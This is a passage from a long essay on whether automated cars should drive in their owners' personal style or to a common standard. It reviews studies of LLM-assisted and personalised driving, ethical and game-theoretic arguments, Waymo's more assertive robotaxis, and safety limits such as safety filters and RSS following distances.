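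Software turns the speech into text and sends it to GPT-4, a large language model, along with the weather, the speed limit and the movements of nearby vehicles. After about 1.6 seconds, GPT-4 returns a short program that changes settings such as the target speed. Purdue University's *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers better with ChatGPT, research shows* explains that the language model only assists the conventional software that drives the car. Before running the program, the car checks that it is valid and safe, and rejects it if, for example, it sets a speed above the limit. After the trip, the person can comment on the driving. The car stores the request, the program and the comment in that person's profile, and GPT-4 uses them next time.

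The researchers tested the system in a car park and on a proving ground with a three-lane highway and an intersection. *LLM4AD* (2024), from the same team, reports seven participants with an average age of just under 27. Participants took over whenever they found the car's driving unsatisfactory, and the takeover rate is the share of drives in which they did so.

| Takeover rate, keyword system → Talk2Drive | Direct request | Strong hint | Mild hint |
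|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.33 → 0.07 | 0.63 → 0.20 | 0.77 → 0.31 |
| Intersection | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.21 |
| Car park | 0.07 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.67 → 0.24 |

Takeovers fell by more than half in every case. Cui and colleagues highlight a 75.9% reduction, while an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2023), claimed up to 90.1%.

These figures are weaker evidence about personal style than they seem, because the comparison system responded only to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". A passenger who said she felt sick would presumably have got no response, which gave her good reason to take over. The table mainly shows that people prefer a car that understands their requests. The researchers did not tell participants which system they were using, but a car that did not respond to hints would have been easy to recognise.

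A smaller test, in the car park, addresses the question more directly. Three drivers used Talk2Drive with and without its memory of their earlier comments. With the memory, their takeover rates fell from 0.14 to 0.07, from 0.23 to 0.08 and from 0.29 to 0.18. The paper gives these rates but not the number of drives. The first driver's improvement could be a difference of one takeover, since two takeovers in 14 drives would give a rate of 0.14 and one would give 0.07. The car also followed a fixed path and changed only its speed, which is a small part of driving style.

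The team later ran a second trial, again with seven people, on a closed track. This trial used a smaller model that runs inside the car and also uses the car's camera. Autoware, the open-source project whose software drove the Lexus in the first trial, reports that takeovers fell by up to 76.9%.

### When the car's style matches the driver's

Sun and colleagues compared personalised and standard driving more directly. They put 36 drivers (average age 36) into a simulator with a 360-degree view. Each person first drove by hand, then rode in the police officers' standard car and in a personalised car based on the speed, acceleration and typical reactions from their manual drive. Half of them rode in the personalised car first. The personalised car's speed matched the driver's fairly closely (a correlation of 0.67), and its acceleration less so (0.39).

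On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust in the personalised car at 4.32 and in the standard car at 3.88. The difference is a little over a third of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). They rated comfort at 5.0 and 4.6 respectively on a six-point scale. That difference was not significant, although Sun and colleagues say it was in their discussion. Participants also complained that the standard car did not respond to drivers who wanted to change lanes, so some of the extra trust may reflect better driving rather than more familiar driving. The same doubt applies to the simulator test by Dong and colleagues.

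Ma and Zhang also counted takeovers. They used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, and assigned half of each group to an aggressive automated car and half to a defensive one. Everyone rode through 12 city scenes, including a pedestrian running into the road and a car cutting in. The software could handle every scene without help, so no one had to take over to avoid a crash.

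| Ma and Zhang's four groups of eight | Trust (1 to 7) | Comfort (0 to 8) | Takeovers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive driver, defensive car | 6.13 | 6.63 | 1.00 |
| Defensive driver, aggressive car | 4.75 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Aggressive driver, aggressive car | 5.88 | 6.50 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive driver, defensive car | 5.00 | 5.75 | 2.75 |

Trust depended partly on whether the car's driving style matched the driver's. The combination of the two styles accounted for about 22% of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained. In Ma and Zhang's model, drivers took over from the car about a fifth less often for each extra point of acceptance on a nine-point scale.

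The benefit, however, was clear only for defensive drivers, who trusted the defensive car significantly more and took over significantly less. Aggressive drivers' scores favoured the aggressive car, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The averages imply 1.5 takeovers per person if everyone had a matching car, 1.9 if everyone had the defensive car and 2.5 if everyone had the aggressive one. Most of the gain comes from not giving cautious people an aggressive car, which a single defensive style would also achieve.

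Even the remaining gap may come from two drivers. The eight aggressive drivers in the defensive car took over about 22 times. Two of them accounted for 12 of those takeovers, nine by one driver, on straight roads with nothing in the way. Ma and Zhang also left out moderate drivers, who made up 30% of the people they screened.

Larger samples come only from surveys. Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, surveyed 204 people and again found that trust depended on the combination of the driver's style and the car's. They also note that earlier studies disagree on whether drivers trust a car that resembles them, and some researchers have found that people want a car that drives more defensively than they do.

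None of these experiments measured how much of their driving people would hand over in the long run, which the argument depends on. Ma and Zhang's participants could not stop using the automation for good, because the simulator switched it back on after about 760 metres of manual driving. People's first impressions may also not last. *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, by Qu, Zhou and colleagues, reports simulator experiments in which trust rose over a short period of use but had dropped four months later.

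A count of takeovers is a crude measure because it counts a light touch on the brake the same as a sudden grab of the wheel. *Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* improves on it by modelling how strongly drivers intervened as well as how often.

### Would a pleasant car make its driver careless?

A car that regularly annoys its owner at least keeps the owner involved. This could matter a great deal in a supervised system, where the owner is there to catch mistakes the software doesn't detect. If personalisation removes nine in ten takeovers, the owner has less practice at taking over and less reason to expect the ones that remain.

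The evidence for this worry is mostly indirect. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) cites findings that people who drive with automation without encountering its limits soon overestimate it and become careless. Those findings concern what a system can't do, and a car that follows lorries too timidly for its owner's taste hasn't reached a limit. But the two can feel alike to a driver, and a smooth, familiar ride might well encourage someone to believe the car is more capable than it is.

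Sun and colleagues asked participants to rate their own awareness of the situation. The average rating was 55.5 when driving by hand, 53.7 in the standard car and 51.4 in the personalised one. That order fits the objection, but the differences were not significant, and 36 people are too few to rule out a small real decline. Self-ratings are also a poor measure of awareness, since people who have stopped paying attention may not know what they missed. In interviews, participants welcomed the freedom to do other things while the car drove, which is a benefit in a fully automated car but dangerous in one the driver must supervise.

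Supporters can reasonably reply that irritating drivers is a poor way to keep them alert, because it also leads them to switch the system off, and that a camera that checks whether the driver is watching works better. *Acceptance and Trust* also cites evidence that people who met a system's limits, for instance through an unexplained request to take over, did not accept it less. A manufacturer could therefore give owners the style they like and still show them what the car can't do. Tesla's version 15 instead relaxes its checks on the driver in the faster profiles.

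### When fewer takeovers are a bad sign

A low takeover rate could mean that the car drives well, or that it now does what its owner would otherwise have done by hand, including things it shouldn't. The second sometimes happened in the experiments.

Ma and Zhang's aggressive car averaged about 84 km/h on roads with a 72 km/h limit. Three aggressive drivers took over a total of 16 times on clear, straight roads, and in 13 of those cases they then drove faster than the car had. A car that learned from those takeovers would reduce future ones by speeding.

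In Sun and colleagues' simulator, assertive drivers typically tried to stop the vehicle behind from overtaking, and their personalised cars showed a similar pattern of speed and acceleration. The researchers don't report trust by driving style, so it is unclear how much those drivers trusted their cars. The personalised car still had the higher trust score overall, which shows that a trust score can rise while the car copies a bad habit.

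The Talk2Drive trial raises a similar concern at the intersection. When the car did not yield to approaching traffic, its time to collision averaged 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.14 seconds for human drivers who did not yield. Cui and colleagues treat 1.5 seconds as the minimum for safety and write that these runs were above it, but their table shows that they were not. They still gave the car a higher overall driving score than the humans, because both failed on time to collision and the car accelerated more gently. Takeovers at the intersection fell by 56% to 67%, but the paper doesn't report them separately for runs in which the car yielded and runs in which it didn't, so it's unclear whether participants took over during the close calls.

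Talk2Drive's safety check did not prevent this. It can block a target speed above the limit or a lane change into a lane that doesn't exist, but a car can obey both rules and still pull out too close to someone. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a separate safety assessment, ran the Talk2Drive code with several language models and found safety-relevant failures even under ideal test conditions. It looked mainly at slow responses and how well the models' decisions matched human values, and did not estimate how often such failures would occur on the road.

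Ma and Zhang themselves recommend only slight adjustments towards the owner's style, within a safe range, and warn against building a very aggressive car just to win aggressive drivers' trust. This weakens the argument that matching owners' style keeps them using the car, at least for aggressive drivers. They may take over and speed if the car won't. A car that speeds for them would keep them using it, but would lose some of its safety advantage.

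Letting a car drive as its owner prefers could still be worthwhile if the owner drives badly enough by hand. In Ma and Zhang's study, two aggressive drivers took over from the aggressive car when a slow vehicle ahead braked. The car had been set for a time to collision of 2.5 seconds. When the two drivers braked by hand, that time fell to 0.41 seconds on average, and they came within about a metre and a half of the vehicle in front.

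## The case for one driving standard on a shared road

The case for a common standard starts with other road users, who are affected by every gap a car leaves and every merge and overtake it makes. When the car in the lorry scene pulls out, the driver coming up in the next lane may have to brake. She gains nothing from the owner's taste for overtaking and did not agree to it. The experiments on personalised cars recorded how the person in the car felt about the driving, but not how people nearby felt about it.

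### Consent to risk

A strict consent requirement would rule out all driving, because every car puts pedestrians at some risk and no driver asks their permission. Bhargava and Berkey point out in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that most people still consider ordinary driving permissible. The usual reasoning is that car travel is valuable enough to justify its unavoidable risk. An owner who simply likes smaller gaps can't justify their added risk this way, because the car could make the same trip with larger ones.

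Bhargava and Berkey propose that when two ways to reach the same end are equally available and about equally effective and costly, a person must not use the one that puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury. They argue that a slightly stronger version of this principle best explains why drunk driving is wrong. They conclude that people will have to give up driving by hand once automated cars are safer, as easy to buy and no more expensive. They don't discuss driving styles, but the principle arguably fits a choice between styles even better than a choice between cars, because both styles come with the same car and switching is free.

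The argument's weak point is the phrase "about as costly", because Bhargava and Berkey count inconvenience as a cost and a defensive style takes longer. But they also cite the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, who holds that it is reasonable to ask people to put up with great inconvenience to avoid killing others. Waiting 48 seconds behind a lorry is a minor inconvenience. They consider even a 5 or 10% increase in the risk of death or serious injury significant when it falls on a large population. The argument is therefore strong against any style that adds that much risk, but it gives no reason to forbid a style that is just as safe for everyone else.

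Some have also argued for the owner's choice on the basis of consent. Hot Air's *You should have a say in your robot car's code of ethics* (2014) reproduces part of an article by the robot ethicist Jason Millar, who compared carmakers to doctors. He suggested that if a carmaker fails to get a user's informed consent on a matter of deep moral commitment, the law could treat the failure as a product defect. The comparison works for risks that the user alone bears, such as a patient's risk in an operation, but an owner who agrees to tight merges is also accepting a risk on behalf of the driver in the next lane.

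### People on foot and on bicycles

When a car squeezes past a cyclist, its owner saves a few seconds and the cyclist takes most of the danger. Two drivers can cut in on each other, but a cyclist can't put a driver at similar risk in return.

In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) treat good driving as a question of what road users owe each other. (Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.) They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. They suggest that roads come fairly close to this in real life, because the same person may be a driver, a passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist in a single week. Someone who didn't know whether she would be in the car or on the bicycle would probably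 not let the car's owner decide how closely it passes cyclists.

People do not share these roles equally. Someone who cannot afford a car, or is too young to drive one, bears the risk of close passes but never gets the time they save. This makes the unfairness worse and gives car owners less reason to agree to a fair rule than the thought experiment suggests.

A car that learns from its owner might also learn the owner's prejudices. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) cites studies showing that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when they yield. A car trained on such driving could learn the same bias, even if the owner was unaware of it and no engineer intended to copy it.

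Himmelreich also imagines owners paying for a different setting, for example to get through traffic faster when they are late for a meeting. He leaves open whether anyone should allow it. If cities did, richer owners would save time partly by making people at the kerb wait longer, and those people would receive none of the money.

A common standard would prevent both problems only if it were the same in every neighbourhood. Himmelreich warns that American compensation law gives manufacturers a reason to vary the standard. Damages depend on the income that a victim's dependants lose, so a company that wanted to limit its costs would have its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. It could do this even if it offered customers no choice of style.

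### Knowing what the next car will do

A pedestrian stepping onto a crossing has to guess what the approaching car will do. If the car drives itself, her best guide is probably how similar cars have behaved before. But she can't tell from the kerb whether a Tesla is using its Sloth or Mad Max driving profile, and she couldn't recognise a style the car had learned from its owner, which wouldn't even have a name. Under a common standard, her experience with one car would be a good guide to the next.

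Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish what people expect other drivers to do from what they think drivers ought to do. For example, people expect some drivers to speed even though they think those drivers shouldn't. They base good driving on what people think drivers ought to do, as far as a society agrees on it and a car can physically do it. A car that copies its owner instead reproduces what drivers actually do.

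The paper also observes that traffic conflicts usually begin when someone's behaviour surprises other road users. It describes how to measure this surprise by comparing what a car was likely to do next with what it did. A merge at a reasonable speed and distance could therefore still cause a conflict because other road users didn't expect it.

Predictability is not an argument for caution, though. On a road where everyone merges into one-second gaps, a car that waits for a three-second gap may be the one that surprises other drivers. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that what counts as cutting someone off in one region may be normal and even necessary in another. A standard aimed at predictability would have to allow for local customs, including some its supporters dislike.

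### What carries over from crash dilemmas

Much of the argument about owners' settings has concerned unavoidable crashes, where the car must, say, either hit a pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger. Lin (2014) objected in *Here's a terrible idea* to letting customers choose what the car does. One customer might have the car value his life above all others, while another might prefer it to minimise total harm. Lin warned that giving customers this choice might free the manufacturer from blame but could leave users solely responsible.

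Tuffley (2014), in *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners*, accepted that responsibility would shift and thought it should, since tools are extensions of the people who use them. He cited a poll of a robotics website's readers in which 44% wanted to choose for themselves, 33% wanted lawmakers to decide and 12% wanted the manufacturer to. Because it polled only those readers, it is a poor guide to public opinion.

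*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how such a setting might work. The knob runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. In the detailed version, the passenger gives his life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the action with the lower result.

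Suppose the passenger gives his own life a weight of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian's. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing him, and going straight has a 70% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the car picks the lower score and goes straight. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.35, and it would swerve.

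Contissa and colleagues give a legal reason for letting the passenger, whose life is at stake, make this choice with the knob. A driver in mortal danger who saves himself at someone else's expense can often plead necessity, but courts may well reject that plea from a programmer who made the same choice months earlier, when he was in no danger.

Even so, Contissa and colleagues have doubts about letting passengers turn the knob all the way toward selfishness. A passenger who valued his life 99 times as highly as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare himself a 2% risk of dying. They question whether the law would excuse this. They want regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and think insurers should charge more for selfish settings.

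Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) would not let owners choose their cars' ethical settings. As Contissa and colleagues summarise their position, personal settings would lead to results that society doesn't want. A mandatory setting that minimises everyone's risk would serve people better, even though a car would sometimes sacrifice its own passenger. Gogoll and Müller see the choice of settings as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had been selfish. An owner gains from a car that puts him first, but loses more because everyone else's car puts its owner first.

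Bonnefon and colleagues found survey evidence of this temptation in 2016, as reported by Contissa and colleagues. People approved of cars that minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers, and most disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Contissa and colleagues fear that many people would refuse to use automated cars under such a law. Bhargava and Berkey partly answer this worry by arguing that, if automated cars are safer overall, people are at less risk riding in one that does not favour its passengers than driving themselves. This is a good reason to accept such a car, though buyers may not find it persuasive.

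The legal case for the knob does not carry over to daily driving. An owner who likes to follow half a second behind other vehicles is in no danger until his car does it, so he could hardly plead necessity. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory settings and proposes having none. That proposal does not carry over either, because a car has to follow the vehicle ahead at some distance, even if it can do without a rule for choosing victims.

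The argument about selfishness carries over better. *Mandatory Ethics Settings for the Greater Good*, a student essay from the University of Maryland, describes an owner who wants to keep others safe but would also like to go faster, and who picks a riskier setting because a crash seems too unlikely to worry about. The essay is not an authority, but people probably do think like this. The owner is weighing a few seconds of his time against a tiny risk to a stranger, rather than his life against someone else's as he would in a crash dilemma.

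Himmelreich explains why tiny risks matter more when software does the driving. How one reasonable person approaches a crossing makes little difference overall, but a program sets how every car running it approaches every crossing, so driving behaviour becomes "a general policy". Writing in 2018, he assumed that automated cars would all drive in the same style, which would change if they learned from their owners. But an instruction to copy the owner is also a general policy, and a manufacturer could apply it to all its customers' cars in one update.

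In a crash dilemma, somebody will get hurt, and passengers are better off in a car that protects them, whatever setting other people choose. At a merge, by contrast, everyone usually gets through unharmed, and whether pushing in helps may depend on whether the other car pushes in too.

### A game for two cars

Suppose two self-driving cars reach a merge at the same time. A courteous car makes room, and an assertive one takes the gap. The table uses invented numbers to show your score for the encounter, which combines time, comfort and safety.

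| Your car | Other car courteous | Other car assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 3 | 1 |
| Assertive | 4 | 2 or 0 |

If two assertive cars score 2 each, this is a prisoner's dilemma. You do better with an assertive car whether the other car is courteous (4 points instead of 3) or assertive (2 instead of 1). The other owner reasons the same way, so you both choose assertive cars and score 2. A promise to be courteous won't hold, because whoever breaks it gains a point. A binding rule that requires courteous cars would leave both owners better off, with 3 points each.

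Now suppose that two assertive cars score 0, because both brake hard at the last moment or scrape each other. Game theorists call this version chicken. A car that meets an assertive one now does better to give way and score 1, so being assertive is the better choice only while fewer than half the cars are assertive. The mix settles at half. An assertive car then scores 4 or 0 with equal chance, and a courteous car scores 3 or 1. Both average 2, so no car gains by switching, but the average is a point lower than if all the cars were courteous.

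A rule that made every car courteous would therefore gain each owner one point in both versions. The versions differ in how much weaker measures can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, an average penalty of half a point for each assertive merge, perhaps through higher insurance premiums, would change nobody's behaviour, because assertive cars would still score half a point more than courteous ones. In chicken, the same penalty would cut the share of assertive cars from a half to a quarter and raise everyone's average score to 2.5, even after the penalties.

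A simple priority rule, such as letting the car on the main road go first, also works better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the car that has to yield scores 1 by obeying and 0 by pushing in, so its owner has no reason to cheat. Owners who took turns having priority would average 2.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the yielding car would score 2 by pushing in, so the rule would have to be enforced.

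If merging is a prisoner's dilemma, the case for a strict common standard is strong, because half-measures fail. If it is chicken, the case for doing something is just as strong, but a uniform style is only the most thorough of several remedies. Near misses and scraped doors make a payoff of 0 seem plausible when both cars refuse to back down, which would make merging a game of chicken. But well-built software might avoid such standoffs. A payoff of 2 would then be more accurate, and good engineering would have made the strict standard more necessary by turning merging into a prisoner's dilemma.

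Neither version shows that everyone would welcome the rule at first. If only one car in ten is assertive, its owner averages 3.6 in the game of chicken and the others average 2.8. The rule would lower the assertive owner's average by 0.6. He benefits in the end only if, without the rule, enough other owners would have made their cars assertive too.

The result also depends on an assertive car and a courteous one scoring less in total (5) than two courteous cars (6). If the owner in a hurry were on the way to a hospital and taking the gap were worth 6 to him, the total would be 7, and a rule against taking it would do harm. Only measurements of traffic and crashes can show which numbers are realistic.

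The game leaves out cyclists and pedestrians. A cyclist beside an assertive car may get the payoff of 1 but can never get the 4. She is therefore not covered by the bargain among owners, in which each gives up an advantage so that the others will too. Only the arguments from consent and fairness apply to her.

### Whose taste would it be?

Someone has to set a common standard. Sun and colleagues consulted police officers, and some of the people who rode in the resulting car found it too slow. If the officers had been writing a law, every car would have to drive that way.

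Experts don't agree on what good driving is either. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues collected definitions from earlier research that describe a good driver as courteous, assertive, empathetic, compliant or fuel-efficient. In one study, people based their definition of a good driver on their own driving.

Himmelreich argues that deep disagreement makes the question political. People who keep disagreeing about values still have to share a road, and they need a compromise they can accept more than they need the morally correct gap. In a popular article, *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, he writes that a city or a society has to agree on the answers. Legislatures already set speed limits this way, and drivers who think a limit is too low can campaign to change it.

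A personal style also imposes somebody's taste on other people. An owner who likes tight merges imposes that preference on every driver his car merges in front of, and those drivers have no vote on it. This is probably the better reply, since it holds even where the political process works badly.

Turning a compromise into software is harder. Himmelreich points out that people know what "slow down" means at a crossing but can't easily make it precise. The right speed depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are on that street at that hour. Under ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethics of automated driving, cars should show respect and kindness to other road users. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call the standard's principles laudable but of little practical help. They also describe two mathematical models of how a careful driver reacts, both in a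 UN regulation. Researchers compared the models with recorded human driving and found that one generally reacted to hazards later than people do and the other earlier.

A precise target can also encourage the wrong behavior. If insurers charge more for hard braking, drivers have a reason to avoid it even when it would prevent a collision. A first common standard would probably contain some arbitrary numbers and a few bad ones. The arbitrary ones are tolerable, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on, but the bad ones would be in every car at once until somebody corrected them.

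### Waymo's cars stop hanging back

Robotaxi fleets are the closest thing so far to a single driving style for all cars, because one company programs every car in a fleet. *Robotaxi hooligans*, by Sellers, reports that Waymo's Jaguars for years hung back at junctions and gave way at four-way stops. Critics of a common standard could have predicted trouble, because human drivers can push in front of such cars, and pedestrians who know that a car will always stop can walk out in front of it. Himmelreich also discusses this exploitation by pedestrians. In the game, a courteous car among assertive human drivers scores 1 every time.

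In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo had changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars now hesitate less, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. Some of the reported behaviour, such as illegal U-turns and rolling through stop signs, is against the law and so goes beyond style.

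Passengers had reason to welcome the change. An excerpt of the article on the website Human Progress includes the experience of Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos. One of them once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but now has no problem with it.

The new style looked different to pedestrians. One named Schreiber told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo caught him "off guard" by starting to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. These anecdotes can't show whether the new style causes more crashes.

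Waymo's change partly addresses the worry about exploitation. A common standard doesn't have to be too cautious, and if it is, a company can correct it in every car without asking each passenger to choose a bolder style. Some of the exploitation may be welcome. Himmelreich asks whether pedestrians should have greater priority to cross the street anywhere. If a city decided they should, it would want people to step out with confidence. Human drivers who cut in are a harder problem, because a standard for automated cars doesn't apply to them.

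According to WDEF, Waymo says it aims for assertiveness so that its cars blend in and are more predictable. They may be more predictable to the driver behind. But a fleet with one style stops being predictable when the company changes that style. Schreiber had learned the old style, and after the new programming he could no longer rely on his experience to predict what the cars would do.

Waymo also chose the new style itself, partly so that it could expand, and the pedestrians on the crossings had no more say in it than they would have in an owner's settings. A company that wants to please its passengers has much the same reason to take the gap as an owner in a hurry. Two rival robotaxi companies, each with a single style for its whole fleet, would face the same incentives as two owners at a merge, but with many more cars.

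## The case for personal style within common limits

Under this middle position, owners decide freely on matters that affect only them, and public authorities set limits on choices that affect other people. For example, a public limit on how tightly a car may merge would apply to both robotaxi companies and private owners, who could still choose whatever the limit didn't cover. This works only if someone can tell which choices affect other people.

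### Sorting choices by who bears the result

| Choice | Who mostly bears the result | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Parking space | The owner | The owner |
| Route | The owner | The owner |
| Cabin comfort, such as how gently the car takes a bend | People in the car | The owner |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead | People in both vehicles | The owner, above a public minimum |
| Speed | Everyone nearby | The owner, below a public maximum |
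| Yielding at merges and crossings | Whoever is waiting | Mostly the public |
| Distance when passing a cyclist | The cyclist | The owner, above a public minimum |

Tesla's version 15 remembers habits from both ends of this table. It remembers where the owner likes to park, which concerns only the owner, and the speed cameras where the car no longer slows down, which concern other people too.

Even the top rows have exceptions. A shortcut may run past a school, and a convenient parking space may block a wheelchair ramp. These cases are fairly easy to handle, because cities can close streets and forbid parking on ramps no matter who is driving.

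Gentle braking is harder to classify as personal style or a matter for common limits, because it affects the driver behind as well as the owner's comfort. A car that stops from 72 km/h at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres, and one that brakes half as hard needs 133. The gentler car starts to slow much earlier, perhaps when a driver close behind sees no reason for it. If both cars are approaching a red light, that driver loses nothing, since she has to stop anyway. But she may lose a few seconds if she wants to turn off just before the light, and she may hit the car in front if she isn't paying attention.

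*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of Californian crashes involving self-driving cars. In 57% of them, a human driver rear-ended the self-driving car, often because it did something the human didn't expect. The figure is old and doesn't show how many of these cars were braking gently. Harsh braking would also give the driver behind less time to react, so a rule against gentle braking could easily do more harm than good. A sensible compromise would let the owner choose the braking style on an empty road and limit that choice when someone is close behind.

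The sorting therefore has to consider the situation as well as the type of choice, and it has to handle results that people share. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that avoiding a collision benefits both cars, so the benefit is hard to assign to either side. Limits should treat a shared risk as public, because the owner can't consent to it for anyone else.

A limit can't forbid every effect on other people, though. Three researchers from the driver-assistance company Mobileye consider a rule that a car may change lanes only if everyone else can carry on undisturbed. They reject it because such a car would block traffic (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). In the lorry scene, a workable limit might let the car pull out if the driver behind only has to ease off the accelerator, but not if she has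 to brake hard.

### Checking what the learned style proposes

One way to build such a car is to put a fixed safety check after the learned style. The car chooses a manoeuvre in its owner's style, such as pulling out to pass the lorry, and the check predicts whether it would stay within the limits. The check changes the manoeuvre only if it would break them, and then only as much as needed, perhaps by delaying the overtake until the next car has gone by.

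Engineers call this a safety filter. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) adapts it to software that has several reasonable options. Suppose the owner's style gives overtaking a probability of 80% and staying behind the lorry 20%. A filter given only the preferred option might look for the safe path nearest to an overtake, which could leave the car hovering near the lane line. The 2026 filter instead looks for the safe path that departs least from the whole set of probabilities, so it should be able to fall back on the owner's second choice. It measures the departure by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

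Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, build the limit into the learning method. They write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time, such as coming to a full stop before a stop sign. Each drive gets a score that is positive if it obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and the size of the score shows by how much.

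The owner's taste sets the weights on the parts of the rule. In a simplified example, a car approaching a pedestrian must stay back from the crossing and below a speed limit, and each drive's score is the smaller of its two weighted margins. Drive A has a margin of 3 on distance and 1 on speed, while drive B has 1 on distance and 2 on speed. With both weights at 1, the drives tie at 1 point. If the weight on distance is halved, A wins by 1 to 0.5. If the weight on speed is halved instead, B wins by the same score. A third drive breaks the speed limit and has a margin of −1 on speed. Because the weights are always positive, its score is negative whatever the owner prefers, so it always ranks last.

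Karagulle and colleagues tested this with eight people in each of two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Participants chose between pairs of lawful drives, and the software learned from some of the choices and predicted the rest. It was right 77% of the time at the stop sign and 91% at the crossing, compared with 76% to 77% and 88% to 89% for two standard learning methods. Guaranteeing that the software ranked lawful drives above unlawful ones therefore did not make its predictions worse.

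The researchers then used one participant's choices to compare lawful drives with ones that broke the stop-sign rule. When trained only on lawful drives, the standard methods ranked the lawful drive higher in 40% and 31% of pairs. After training that included violations, they reached 87% and 100%. The new method scored 100% both times because its mathematics guarantees that result. An owner who likes rolling through stop signs can't teach the software to prefer that, but it fits as many of her other choices as it can.

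This guarantee covers only the rules someone has written down, and the study ranked simulated drives without controlling a car. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) continues this research, applying the approach to robotics and Formula 1.

Some recent systems let the owner's style change the safety margin, which defeats the purpose of a common limit. In the *Drive My Way* system, described earlier, Wang and colleagues allow a shorter time to collision when the owner asks for aggressive driving. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with aggressive, normal and conservative styles that adjusts the balance between safety and style as the risk changes. Pei, Li and colleagues criticise fixed safety settings partly because aggressive drivers may prefer tighter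 margins. That is a reason to give those drivers a livelier ride, but a tighter margin also affects the people in the car ahead.

Limits may leave an owner with less personal style than she hoped for. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of their car whose priorities for safety, efficiency and comfort stayed the same whatever the owner asked, although its safety threshold still changed. It completed 71% of routes whether asked to drive aggressively or conservatively, but its average speed barely differed (7.9 metres per second when aggressive, 7.8 when conservative). The version with adjustable priorities had a much more visible style but was less reliable when driving aggressively.

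A safety check also has no effect once the owner takes over to drive faster, as some of Ma and Zhang's participants did. In cars that still have manual controls, limits on the software could prompt more owners to take over.

### How close may a car follow?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics, starting from five rules:

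- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't take the right of way if others haven't given it.
- Be careful where visibility is poor.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they work out the distance at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes. They assume that the rear car might be accelerating until it responds:

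d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than *a* before responding and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *B*. If *d* is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it responds, by which time it is doing 31 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the minimum distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. Changing only the rear car's braking gives very different results:

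| Braking assumed for the rear car | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s |

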